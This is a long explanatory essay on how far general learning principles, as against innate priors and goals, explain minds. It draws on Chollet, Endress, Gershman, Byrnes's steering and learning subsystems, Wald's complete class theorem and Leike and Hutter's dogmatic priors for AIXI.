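Interpreters start with a mature mind and work back to what it assumes. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that we cannot tell what a mind's abilities show unless we know what it started with. Two people might both score 90 per cent in a French exam, although one grew up in Lyon and the other began learning French a month ago. Only the beginner's score is evidence of a remarkable ability to learn.

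Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that engineers can give a machine skill either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited data. His example of built-in knowledge is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. A program that relied on data instead could store a good response to millions of situations in a video game and always use the one stored for the most similar situation. With enough data it would play superbly, but it would be useless at any other game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into new skills. Under this definition, measuring a system's intelligence requires stating its priors.

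He then lists the priors that people have. Some concern the body, such as a baby's grasping reflex and the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. Others concern how to learn, and may include assumptions that events have causes and that the world is continuous in space and time. For knowledge about the world, Chollet relies on a theory called Core Knowledge, which developmental psychologists base largely on experiments with infants. It has four parts:

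- **Objects:** things hold together as they move, do not pop in and out of existence, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents:** some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Numbers:** people can represent small quantities, compare them, and add or subtract them.
- **Geometry:** people have a sense of distance, direction, and whether one thing is inside another.

This list is short, and Chollet expects it to be, because evolution can write only a little information into DNA, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. For the same reason, he thinks humans share most of this knowledge with other primates. Some of his items, such as the assumption about causes, could fit equally well on Goyal and Bengio's list of general principles. Chollet gives a good reason to find out what a mind's priors are, but no reason to expect many of them. He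 also says little about goals. He assumes in his formal model that the system is trying to become good at the task, but a student who thinks an exam is pointless may do badly whatever her priors are.

### Many methods, or one

Marvin Minsky expected a much longer list. His remark that there is no trick comes from *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He begins the section by observing that people can go a lifetime without putting a fork in an eye or leaving a room by the window. He explains that people have many imperfect methods for everything, so when one fails, another can take over. Some of these methods evolved in fish, reptiles and earlier mammals, and others come from culture. People also have "censors" that record how a method went wrong and keep people from using it again.

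This is a good explanation of why a mind with many methods would be reliable, but it does not show that the methods must come from many sources. Minsky himself says that each person develops some of them individually, and a single way of learning might produce many of them.

Minsky's view also makes it harder to list a mind's goals. He said in an interview that "there really isn't any survival instinct", only a collection of mechanisms that each help with some problem. If so, a biologist who writes that a moth wants to survive is summarising what its mechanisms usually achieve, and the summary fails when the moth flies into a candle. Lewis allowed for something similar in people. A compulsive thief may have desires so confused that several interpretations fit about equally well and none fits perfectly.

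The psychologist Ansgar Endress disputes the idea that learners prefer whatever is simplest. The title of his paper, *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023), refers to the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to describe each planet's motion. Nielsen used the history of astronomy to argue that simple laws can lie behind complicated appearances. Endress points out that for astronomers who calculated with ruler and compass, epicycles were a very efficient way to work out where a planet would appear. He argues that what is simple for a mind likewise depends on the tools it has. For example, a program for multiplying can be as short as one for adding if the programming language has commands for both, but it has to be longer if the language can only add.

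The experiments Endress reviews support this. Adults learn a pattern of repeated sounds when vowels carry it but fail to notice the same pattern in consonants. Rats learn both equally well. The rule is equally simple in both cases, so its simplicity cannot explain why people find one version harder. Endress also tests the proposal that infants learn words by finding the vocabulary that gives the shortest total description of what they hear. He calculates that after a minute of hearing "dog" repeated and then "pig" repeated, such a learner should conclude that the words are "dogdogdog" and "pigpigpig". After two minutes, each word should be one syllable longer.

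The most important example for priors and goals is an experiment by Gweon and colleagues with 15-month-olds. The researchers showed each infant a transparent box of blue and yellow balls, took out three blue ones and made them squeak, then gave the infant a yellow ball. Infants squeezed it more often if the box was mostly blue than if it was mostly yellow. The researchers explained this with a Bayesian model in which infants compare two hypotheses, that all the balls squeak and that only the blue ones do. The model also assumes that the experimenter is equally likely to have picked only from the squeaky balls or from the whole box.

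Let β be the proportion of blue balls. If only the blue balls squeak, the chance of drawing three blue balls is 1 when the experimenter picks from the squeaky ones and β³ when she picks from the whole box. The average is (1 + β³) / 2. If all the balls squeak, the chance is β³ either way. The ratio of this chance to the average is 2β³ / (1 + β³), and a larger ratio gives an infant more reason to squeeze the yellow ball. Endress then supposes that infants want squeaky balls of any colour. If all the balls squeak, the chance of getting three squeaky ones is 1, and the ratio becomes 2 / (1 + β³).

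| What infants want, according to the model | Ratio for a box that is 75% blue | Ratio for a box that is 25% blue |
|---|---|---|
| Squeaky blue balls | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Squeaky balls of any colour | 1.41 | 1.97 |

With the new goal, the model predicts more squeezing when the box is mostly yellow, which is the opposite of what infants did. Endress concludes that the original model succeeded because of an assumption about what infants like. This may not be quite fair, because the probabilities in the model describe what infants saw, so Endress may have changed the assumption about what infants notice instead of what they want. Either way, the same rule gives opposite predictions depending on what the modeller puts into it. Endress thinks psychologists will have to discover by experiment which tools human learners have, and says that nobody yet has a complete list.

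### What a goal is

The squeaky balls show how easily a theorist can get a goal wrong, or fail to notice having assumed one. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) hold that a goal steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. This distinguishes it from a desire, which a person may never act on, and from a habit, which may not be rational. Goals also combine with each other and with knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that it helps, although the goal has not changed.

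Because goals combine in this way, a record of behaviour can't replace knowledge of the goals themselves. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the blue cheese is to the left of the direct route to the big cheese and the pink one is to the right. The rat rationally bends its path left when it wants the blue cheese and right when it wants the pink one. An observer predicting its path when it wants all three might average these two paths, but the average runs straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. An observer who first combined the goals, and then asked what a rational rat would do, would get the right answer.

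Writing down a goal is hard because different sets of numbers can express the same goal. If we multiply each of the calm animal's losses by 10 and add 5, the loss from running goes from 1 to 15 and the expected loss from staying after a rustle goes from 0.92 to about 14.2, so the animal still stays. Abel and Ho therefore treat rewards as a notation for which ways of behaving the agent prefers over others.

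Some notations cannot express every goal. In reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards by trial and error, the reward usually depends only on the current situation, not on what happened earlier. Abel and Ho report a proof that no reward of this kind can express certain goals. For example, suppose a courier must pass through two gates on the same side, either both left or both right. For left-left to score more than left-right, going left at the second gate must earn more than going right. For right-right to score more than right-left, going right at the second gate must earn more. These cannot both be true unless the reward also depends on what the courier did at the first gate. Even a goal that can be stated in one English sentence may need a richer formal language than engineers normally use.

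### Goals made on the fly

Even a perfect notation would not give us a complete list of someone's goals if they kept inventing new ones. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that the ability to invent goals is an important part of human intelligence. He cites an experiment in which researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach of 4- and 5-year-olds and others so high that the children had to jump. When an adult told them to get a pencil, most took a low one. When the adult invited them to make a game of it, they tended to jump for a high one. Gershman also gives an adult example, a man who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Such people may choose a goal for no practical reason, but they pursue it efficiently once they have it.

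Gershman proposes that people choose goals by how much better things will go than they expect. Let V be the value that an agent would really get from pursuing a goal, and V̂ its current estimate of that value. The attraction of the goal is

U = V − V̂

A girl who can always reach a low shelf expects to succeed and does, so U is zero. U is also zero for jumping onto the roof, which she knows she cannot do. Suppose she thinks she has a 0.3 chance of reaching a certain branch, but her actual chance, with the way she now jumps, is 0.6. If success is worth 1 and we ignore delay, U is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and she goes for the branch. Once her estimate rises to 0.6, U falls to zero, the branch no longer attracts her, and she looks for something else to do. A fuller version of the theory combines U with ordinary value, and people may differ in how much weight they give to each.

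If this is right, no fixed list of goals can be complete, because tomorrow the girl will want something that no list includes today. Defenders of the view can answer that her process for making goals is itself built in. Gershman supports them mathematically, noting that any agent that chooses its own goals can be redescribed as an agent with one fixed objective, as long as we count its internal condition, including its current estimates, as part of its situation.

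This answer preserves the claim that minds have built-in goals, but it reduces the built-in part to a short formula that might apply to everyone, which is just what supporters of general principles were hoping for. We still can't use the formula to predict which branch the girl will jump for unless we know her estimates, and those come from her experience. Evolution must also supply more than the formula, because, as Gershman remarks, an agent free to enjoy anything might enjoy falling off a cliff, and would not live long. He presents the theory as unfinished, and we don't yet know whether it can predict people's choices of goals in any detail.

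### Whether beliefs and wants explain anything

Critics of Lewis have objected that some set of beliefs and desires will fit whatever Karl does. If he goes to the dentist, we can say he wants healthy teeth, and if he stays away, we can say he would rather avoid the pain. A theory that fits every possible action seems to redescribe what he did without explaining it.

The objection fails if the interpreter has to keep the same list from one action to the next, rather than changing it after each. Suppose Karl stays away from the dentist. He may be afraid of the pain, or he may believe that his teeth are fine. If he is afraid, we would expect him to make an appointment when he hears about a new anaesthetic. If he thinks his teeth are fine, we would expect him to ignore the anaesthetic but go if an X-ray showed a cavity. Both lists explain why he stays away, but they lead to different predictions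 about what would get him to go, so at least one can turn out to be wrong.

Dennett goes further and argues that describing people's beliefs and desires reveals something that a complete physical description would leave mysterious. In a story from *The intentional stance*, a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle competes with an ordinary human at making predictions. They overhear a telephone call in which a woman's husband tells her he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and cannot see why the human's guess was any good. Like Romeo at the wall, the husband would have found another way if his road had been closed. Dennett says that such patterns hold despite "physical perturbations and variations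 that might as well be considered random". The Martian calculates each route separately and misses that the husband wants to get home with the wine whichever one he takes.

We may learn from a list of Karl's beliefs and wants that he likes raw eel, but not how he came to like it. Such a list also gives poor predictions when people do not act rationally on what they believe and want. *Grokking the intentional stance* makes the related point that we need further assumptions about a system's architecture and inductive biases to predict its behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

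Chollet notes that people who see a small number of points on a page are very good at finding the shortest route through all of them. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can see all the points, understand the task and want to get it right, so we couldn't predict this failure from a list of what they assume and want. We would need to know how they search for a route.

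## The view that learning is simple but innate drives are not

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks both camps are right, but about different parts of the brain. In his view, most of the human brain is a general-purpose learner, and we could describe its state before it has learned anything fairly briefly. A much smaller part holds inborn drives and reflexes, which differ between species and which nobody could work out from a theory of learning.

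### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes sets out this division in the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. The third post, *Two subsystems*, assigns the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to a "learning subsystem", which makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. Its connections start more or less random, so at first it does nothing useful and may only make the animal twitch. Its regions differ somewhat in layout, but Byrnes expects a few learning rules to cover them all.

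The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "steering subsystem". Byrnes compares it to what programmers call business logic, code that meets a specific practical requirement, such as attaching an extra form to tax returns from Texas. One inborn rule might be to get goosebumps when cold. Another might be to feel hungry when undernourished, reward the cortex for finding food, and reduce fertility until there is more to eat.

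The steering subsystem also trains the learner by sending it rewards and corrections. Engineers can make the same learning algorithm good at chess or at Go by changing the data and the reward. In a deliberately oversimplified example, Byrnes suggests that a human brainstem rewards high social status while a squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts, so two similar learners end up with very different skills.

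Byrnes says the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both the learning and steering subsystems. His view therefore differs from the similar-sounding triune brain theory, a discredited idea from the 1960s in which the rational brain of a mammal sits on top of the brain of a reptile. He also denies that the two subsystems compete. According to Byrnes, a hunger striker's hunger and his wish for freedom both ultimately depend on the steering subsystem, because a cortex that received no rewards would not want anything. This holds even though the man may feel that his hunger is an intrusion and that only the wish for freedom is his own.

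### How a fixed circuit could respond to a learned idea

People care about many things that their genes could not have specified. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of an admired scientist. The capacity for shame may be inborn, but nobody is born with neurons that represent scientists. Genes cannot connect those neurons to a shame circuit in advance, because which neurons come to represent an idea depends on each person's experience.

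Mice have a simpler version of this problem. A dark shape growing in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run. Byrnes argues that this circuit cannot get its information from the visual cortex, because the cortex may not learn to detect such shapes, and if it does, the location of the neurons that detect them is unpredictable. The mouse would therefore need a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem. If Byrnes is right, both systems are necessary, although the neuroscientist David Linden has cited such duplication as an example of clumsy evolution.

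A crude detector can pick out a growing blob, but it can't recognise a colleague. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls *thought assessors*, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict one particular signal in the steering subsystem, such as the signal for tears. *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post, describes how they work:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as the thought of eating a sweet.
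2. Each assessor makes a prediction from the pattern of active neurons. One might predict a sweet taste within a moment, and another might predict no tears. Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, using fixed rules.
4. It may then release hormones or start a movement. It also marks the thought as good or bad, and the cortex keeps good thoughts and replaces bad ones.
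5. The assessors compare their predictions with what the steering subsystem did, and adjust their connections.

The scorecard has the same entries in everyone, so genes can build a circuit that responds to "sweet taste expected", but not one that responds to the idea of a sweet.

A standard learning rule shows how an assessor could find the right neurons. Suppose that one neuron happens to respond to spiders and another to the basement, and that an assessor is learning to predict the alarm that the brainstem sets off at the sight of something skittering. The prediction *p* is the sum of the connection strengths of whichever neurons are active. If the alarm signal *s* is 1 when the alarm goes off and 0 when it does not, each active neuron's connection then changes by

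Δw = 0.25 × (s − p)

| Event | Alarm | Prediction | Spider connection afterwards | Basement connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the basement | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Basement, no spider | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Basement, no spider | 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Spider in the garden | 1 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

If a friend now mentions a spider on your back, the spider neuron becomes active and the assessor predicts an alarm of 0.53, even though the brainstem's detector has not been triggered. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem often acts on such predictions, which would explain why the words alone can make your heart race. The genes did not have to specify which neuron would represent spiders.

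### Laughter and respect

Byrnes works through a full example in *A Theory of Laughter*. Young animals play at fighting and chasing because it is good practice, but a play fight can turn into a real one. Many species therefore have signals that mean "this is only play", such as a dog's bow or a tickled rat's ultrasonic chirps. Byrnes thinks human laughter is one of these signals, produced by a fixed circuit that requires some evidence that the stakes are high and, at the same time, stronger evidence that they are low.

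When a parent tickles a baby, the unexpected touch on a vulnerable place such as the neck is evidence of high stakes, and the baby's trust in the parent is evidence of low stakes. If the tickling becomes too intense, the baby no longer feels safe and pushes the hand away. As the child grows up, its assessors learn to predict the same two signals from more abstract things. A conversation can then set off a circuit that evolved for wrestling, because embarrassment or a broken taboo can raise the heart rate while the company of friends reassures.

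Explaining jokes takes one further step, because a single thought probably cannot be both alarming and reassuring. In one joke, a hunter phones the emergency services about his collapsed friend. The operator tells him to make sure the friend is dead, so the hunter shoots his friend. Byrnes suggests the listener switches quickly between the two meanings of "make sure". Thoughts can change several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so arousal from the alarming thought is still present during the reassuring one.

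Byrnes's theory originally included a third condition, that the animal must be in company, but he dropped it after hearing from an autistic reader whose experience it did not fit. Other counterexamples are easier to explain away. A reader commenting on *A Theory of Laughter* described a car screeching to a halt just short of a pedestrian, which involves danger and then relief but isn't funny. Byrnes replied that the pedestrian would stay on edge for minutes, so the feeling of safety would come too late. That may be true, but until someone can measure the two signals directly, he could answer almost any counterexample this way. Byrnes concedes that this is a fair criticism.

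Marblestone writes that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes says that nobody has yet identified the neurons that control laughter. Destroying one small group of cells in the hypothalamus reduced rodent laughter more than tenfold, which makes that group an obvious candidate. However, other experiments connect those cells with defence, so they may only signal danger, or the damage may have spread to neighbouring cells.

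Wanting a colleague's respect is harder to explain, because the reward depends on what someone else thinks or feels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that crude detectors for faces and voices produce a general signal that another person is present, and that assessors learn to trigger it when we merely think of someone. This signal briefly turns the cortex's attention away from our own bodily feelings, so any feeling the assessors produce in that moment is a guess about the other person's. A fixed circuit rewards us when someone we like seems pleased or when someone we hate suffers.

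The same circuit could make people want to be admired. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about us, so we mostly learn to seek the pleasure that people we like take in us. A colleague's approving nod would then be rewarding even though our genes don't encode the concept of a colleague. Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the proposal goes on, and he calls the particular circuits speculative.

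A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* raised a more general difficulty. The cortex keeps learning, so the patterns that represent a person keep changing, and an assessor that does not adjust will become less accurate. This is not serious for most assessors, because the steering subsystem continues to correct them, but it is more of a problem for the post's account of imprinting. Baby geese follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, including boots and boxes. Byrnes supposes that an assessor learns the object's appearance in those three hours and then stops changing. If he is right, the goose's visual neurons must stay stable enough for the assessor to still recognise the object later.

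### The "sweet lesson" and its evidence

Marblestone calls his conclusion the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in response to Sutton's "bitter lesson". He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored few of the possible training signals, and he thinks they can still learn about those from brains. In 2016 he had already proposed, with Wayne and Kording, that brains have many cost functions. Byrnes's theory adds an account of where these functions are in the brain and how they become connected to learned ideas. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but cites several findings in its favour.

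One is an atlas of the cells in the mouse brain. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in 4.4 million cell nuclei and sorted them into 4,998 types. They counted how many types it took to cover 95 per cent of the mapped spots in each region. The midbrain needed the most, followed by the hypothalamus and two other parts of the brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, since a general learner can repeat a few kinds of cell, while a long list of particular reactions requires many. If the cortex had needed the most types, that would have been some evidence against the theory. But the brainstem also controls breathing and the heartbeat, and might need its variety of cells for those jobs even if it played no part in training the cortex.

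Experiments on loneliness provide more direct evidence. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer the separation, the more contact the mice sought afterwards, although an hour together was enough to make up for five days alone. Some neurons in the hypothalamus were active during isolation and quickly fell silent when the mice met again. Switching these neurons on with light made mice housed with others seek more contact, and the mice avoided a chamber where the researchers did this. Switching the neurons off made isolated mice seek less contact.

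These results show that a social drive exists where Byrnes says it should, and that it works by making isolation unpleasant. Marblestone also cites work on other hypothalamic neurons, which combine sexual drive with social contact to control mating. Neither finding tests the thought assessors. Mice need touch to tell whether they have company, and a fixed circuit could respond to touch without learned ideas.

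In the loneliness experiments, Liu and colleagues compared six strains of mouse and found that isolation affected some strongly and others only weakly. Someone who knew exactly how mice learn would still have to find out how strongly isolation affects each strain.

According to Marblestone, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own part of the mushroom body, the brain region where flies learn associations. This fits a theory in which the brain has many assessors, each with its own teaching signal, and it counts against the idea that every brain learns from a single reward. It doesn't show that the parts of the mushroom body predict innate reactions, which is what assessors are supposed to do.

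Songbirds come closer to testing that idea. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone reports that the bird's dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song, and that these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on what the bird has learned and on who is listening, so it cannot be a fixed response to a sound. But Marblestone says only that the bird has "something like" an assessor, and Byrnes's assessors learn to predict an innate reaction, whereas the bird compares a sound with a memory.

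Two older experiments on rats test the theory better. In one, which Byrnes calls the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned that a signal meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they began to avoid the signal. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats immediately approached the signal eagerly, before tasting the water again. If they had stored only a single score for the signal, they should have kept avoiding it until a new taste changed the score. With a scorecard, one assessor still predicts something bad while another predicts salt, and a fixed circuit can favour salt whenever the body lacks it.

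In the other experiment, surgeons removed the cortex from rats, and the rats still played much as normal rats do. Byrnes cites this as evidence that the drive to play is not in the cortex. If the rats had stopped playing, he would have had to explain why a fixed circuit below the cortex depended on the cortex, the part that learns.

There is also some evidence that crude built-in detectors can lead to sophisticated concepts. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so the model can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. The model also has a built-in face detector, and it learns to tell where people are looking by relying on the assumption that eyes tend to turn towards hands. This shows that the method can work in a computer, but not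 that infants use it.

### How many drives are there?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, agrees with Byrnes about most of this. Neither thinks the cortex fits "evolved modularity", the view that the brain has separate inborn programs for language, physics and social life. In 2015 Cannell called the brain a "universal learning machine". He thinks only its learning and reward machinery, its rough layout and a small library of simple circuits are inborn. In his version of the thought assessors, a crude inborn circuit for some pattern tends to fire at the same time as the cortical neurons that learn the pattern properly. This lets the brain connect the two.

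They disagree about how many drives there are. Cannell thinks an infant is driven mostly by two general signals, one for learning to predict what will happen and one for gaining control and keeping options open. An infant who is learning to control her arms soon discovers that her parents' beliefs also affect what happens to her, so she tries to control those too. Cannell thinks the desire for status grows out of this rather than from a separate drive. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and some instincts that support altruism.

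Byrnes answers that infants cannot work out which actions will leave them with more options, so evolution had to give them rough substitutes, such as a fear of heights. He argues similarly that an animal in the wrong habitat may starve or meet a predator before it can learn from the mistake, so it helps if the right habitat looks attractive. Byrnes suspects this is why people like pictures of water and scattered trees. Cannell doubts it, and surveys of what people hang on their walls are unlikely to settle the matter, because people also choose pictures to impress visitors or to remember someone.

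Status is the more important case. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that children crave admiration very early, when it brings them no obvious benefit. He also says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. Cannell could reply that people who have learned to value admiration go on valuing it when it is useless, much as some rich people go on saving when they no longer need to. Byrnes's better argument is that people vary in how much they want admiration. If they learned to want it because it is useful, nearly everyone would want it, just as nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. But some psychopaths seem hardly to want it. An inborn drive could vary in this way, since people also differ greatly in how sensitive they are to pain,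 which is certainly inborn.

Nielsen pointed out, as did Lillicrap and Kording, that genes hold far too little information to list a brain's connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*, and it might seem to support Cannell's view.

A list of drives would take much less space. Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell thought this sounded reasonable. Five thousand lines of ten words each, at Nielsen's rate of five bits a word, come to 250,000 bits, or one part in 24,000 of the genome's capacity. Even if DNA needed a thousand times as much space as English to specify a drive, the list would easily fit. The bottleneck limits how much of the cortex can be inborn, but we can't infer from it whether people have five social instincts or thirty.

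A foal can walk within hours of birth, and Zador argues that genes must contain compact rules for wiring up circuits that work before much learning has taken place. If such rules also shape the contents of the cortex, genes might be able to connect a drive directly to some cortical neurons, and brains would have less need of thought assessors. Byrnes accepts that dropping the assumption of learning from scratch is one possible solution to his problem, but he thinks too much other evidence supports that assumption.

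Byrnes and Cannell set different standards for understanding the human mind. Byrnes wants an outline of the learning rules and readable pseudocode for each important drive. The pseudocode must fit people's behaviour, make evolutionary sense and correspond to actual neurons. In Cannell's view, the learning rules and the two general signals would explain most of the mind, and the circuits for sex and altruism would explain much of the rest. Even then, we would know how human minds develop but not what any particular mind contains. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes says that understanding the brain well enough to build something similar is much easier than understanding it "full stop". For instance, a person acquires the wish to get out of debt only after learning what debt is, so the wish is not an innate drive.

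Suppose a woman works late every night to win a colleague's respect. Cannell would explain this mainly by her history and by what other people's good opinion has allowed her to do since she was small. Byrnes would also ask how strong her inborn drive for admiration is, because a sister with the same upbringing but a weaker drive might not work late.

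## Do principles settle behaviour when priors and goals are left open?

Some general principles exclude no behaviour when priors or goals are left open. Mathematicians have shown this by stating a principle exactly, leaving the priors or goals unspecified, and working out which behaviour it excludes. These results challenge the hope that principles determine most behaviour and that priors and goals add only the details. Supporters of general principles could hold that hope even if they accept that two sisters who learn alike may want different things.

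### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald began to treat statistics as a game. *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) describes a game in which the statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions, and the Universe chooses the facts. One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the facts are, and better in at least one case. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, any rule that no other rule dominates minimises expected loss for some prior.

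Suppose a forager is sorting mushrooms, which are either safe or poisonous. Three quarters of the poisonous ones have spots, and so do a quarter of the safe ones. Eating a poisonous mushroom has a loss of 4, throwing away a safe one has a loss of 1, and the other outcomes have no loss. The forager can follow one of four simple rules: eat every mushroom, eat none, eat only those with spots, or eat only those without.

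| Rule | Average loss if safe | Average loss if poisonous | Prior for "poisonous" that makes the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat everything | 0 | 4 | below 1/13 |
| Eat only plain ones | 0.25 | 1 | between 1/13 and 3/7 |
| Eat nothing | 1 | 0 | above 3/7 |
| Eat only spotted ones | 0.75 | 3 | none |

Eating only plain mushrooms dominates eating only spotted ones. Nothing dominates the other three rules, and each is best for somebody.

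A graph shows why this has to happen when there are two possible states of the world. Plot each rule as a point, with its loss if the mushroom is safe on the horizontal axis and its loss if the mushroom is poisonous on the vertical axis. The forager may also toss a coin, fair or weighted, to choose between two rules, which gives every point on the line between them. The available points therefore form a solid shape with no dents. Now pick an undominated rule, R. Any rule that beat R in both states would lie below it and to its left, and no available rule does. That empty region has no dents either, so we can draw a straight line through R with the region on one side and the available rules on the other. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the empty region, so we can write it as

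(1 − p) × (loss if safe) + p × (loss if poisonous) = c

for some p from 0 to 1. Every available rule is on the line or above it, so none makes the left-hand side smaller than R does. But the left-hand side is just the expected loss for someone whose prior for "poisonous" is p, and R is therefore best for that person.

van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, states the theorem for any finite number of states and concludes that choosing an undominated rule is equivalent to choosing a prior. (In the other direction there is a small exception, since a rule that is best for someone who gives a state no chance at all may do needlessly badly in that state.) Infinite problems need further conditions. In Owhadi and Scovel's account, Wald required the loss function to be convex and the set of possible decisions to be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and has no missing edges. Lucien Le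 Cam later removed several of the conditions, but had to count limits of Bayesian rules as well as the rules themselves.

Statisticians often cite the theorem in favour of Bayesian reasoning, and it is a good argument that sensible people act as if they had a prior. But knowing that a forager is a perfect Bayesian excludes only one of the four rules, and even that depends on what the forager wants. A rat-catcher who collects mushrooms for their poison might lose 4 by throwing away a poisonous one and 1 by keeping a safe one. If one mushroom in five is poisonous, the rat-catcher's best rule is to keep only the spotted ones. So if both goals and priors are left open, the principle allows all four rules.

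### An ideal agent that obeys any dogma

The forager makes the same decision again and again and learns nothing. A mind that learns from its results might be expected to outgrow a bad prior. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal learner called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Before it has seen anything, it gives environment ν the weight

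w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever actions have the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This is a minor problem for a learner that only makes predictions, because changing the language changes the limit on its number of mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They showed how to build a prior that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, such as always turning left.

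Rewards in their proof range from 0 to 1. They imagine an environment that behaves just as AIXI would normally expect for as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever after the first departure from it. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and AIXI's normal expectations a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The proof then has three steps:

1. While the agent turns left, the dogmatic environment and the normal expectations predict the same observations. No evidence can favour either, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε.
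2. If the agent turned right, it would get 0 in the dogmatic environment and at most 1 otherwise. The expected reward is at most ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. If it turns left, it expects whatever turning left would normally bring.

The agent therefore keeps turning left whenever it would normally expect more than ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, anything above one per cent of the maximum reward is enough to keep it there, even if turning right would bring the maximum for ever. It never finds this out, because it never turns right. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent predicting a string of 0s and 1s that sticks to a policy that is right a third of the time, although tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

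The result is stronger if AIXI cares only about a fixed number of steps, because only finitely many histories can then occur. The policy has an expected reward above zero in each of them, so setting ε below the smallest of these rewards makes the agent follow the policy for its whole life. Leike and Hutter call this corollary "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". So an agent that keeps walking into the same wall all its life may be planning perfectly, given what it expects to happen if it stops.

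They also describe a prior that makes a finite-lived AIXI indifferent between all policies. Holding this prior amounts to believing that somebody has rewired the controls at random, so that pressing "left" is equally likely to count as "left" or "right".

One objection is that nobody would choose such peculiar priors, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a prior natural. One possible requirement is that its programming language can imitate an ordinary language with little extra code. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic language needs at most seven extra bits to do this. Imitating the dogmatic language in the ordinary one takes more code, but mostly because the programmer has to describe the policy, and "always turn left" is short. Someone also had to choose the ordinary language. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking languages according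 to how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable ranking exists.

Learners can recover from a bad prior in some environments. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent eventually does as well as possible in a class of environments where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided it looks further and further ahead. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, but the version they discuss has to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An animal that explored predators this way would soon die.

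### No free lunch for learning

AIXI's trouble comes partly from avoiding punishment, but the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996, applies even to learners that only predict. For example, a lamp with three switches has eight possible settings. A learner sees what the lamp does in five of them and has to predict the other three. The lamp could behave in eight ways across those three settings, and for each setting, it is on in four of those ways and off in four. Any prediction is therefore right in half the cases, and every learner averages 1.5 correct predictions out of three, whether it looks for patterns, tosses a coin, or finds the pattern and predicts the opposite.

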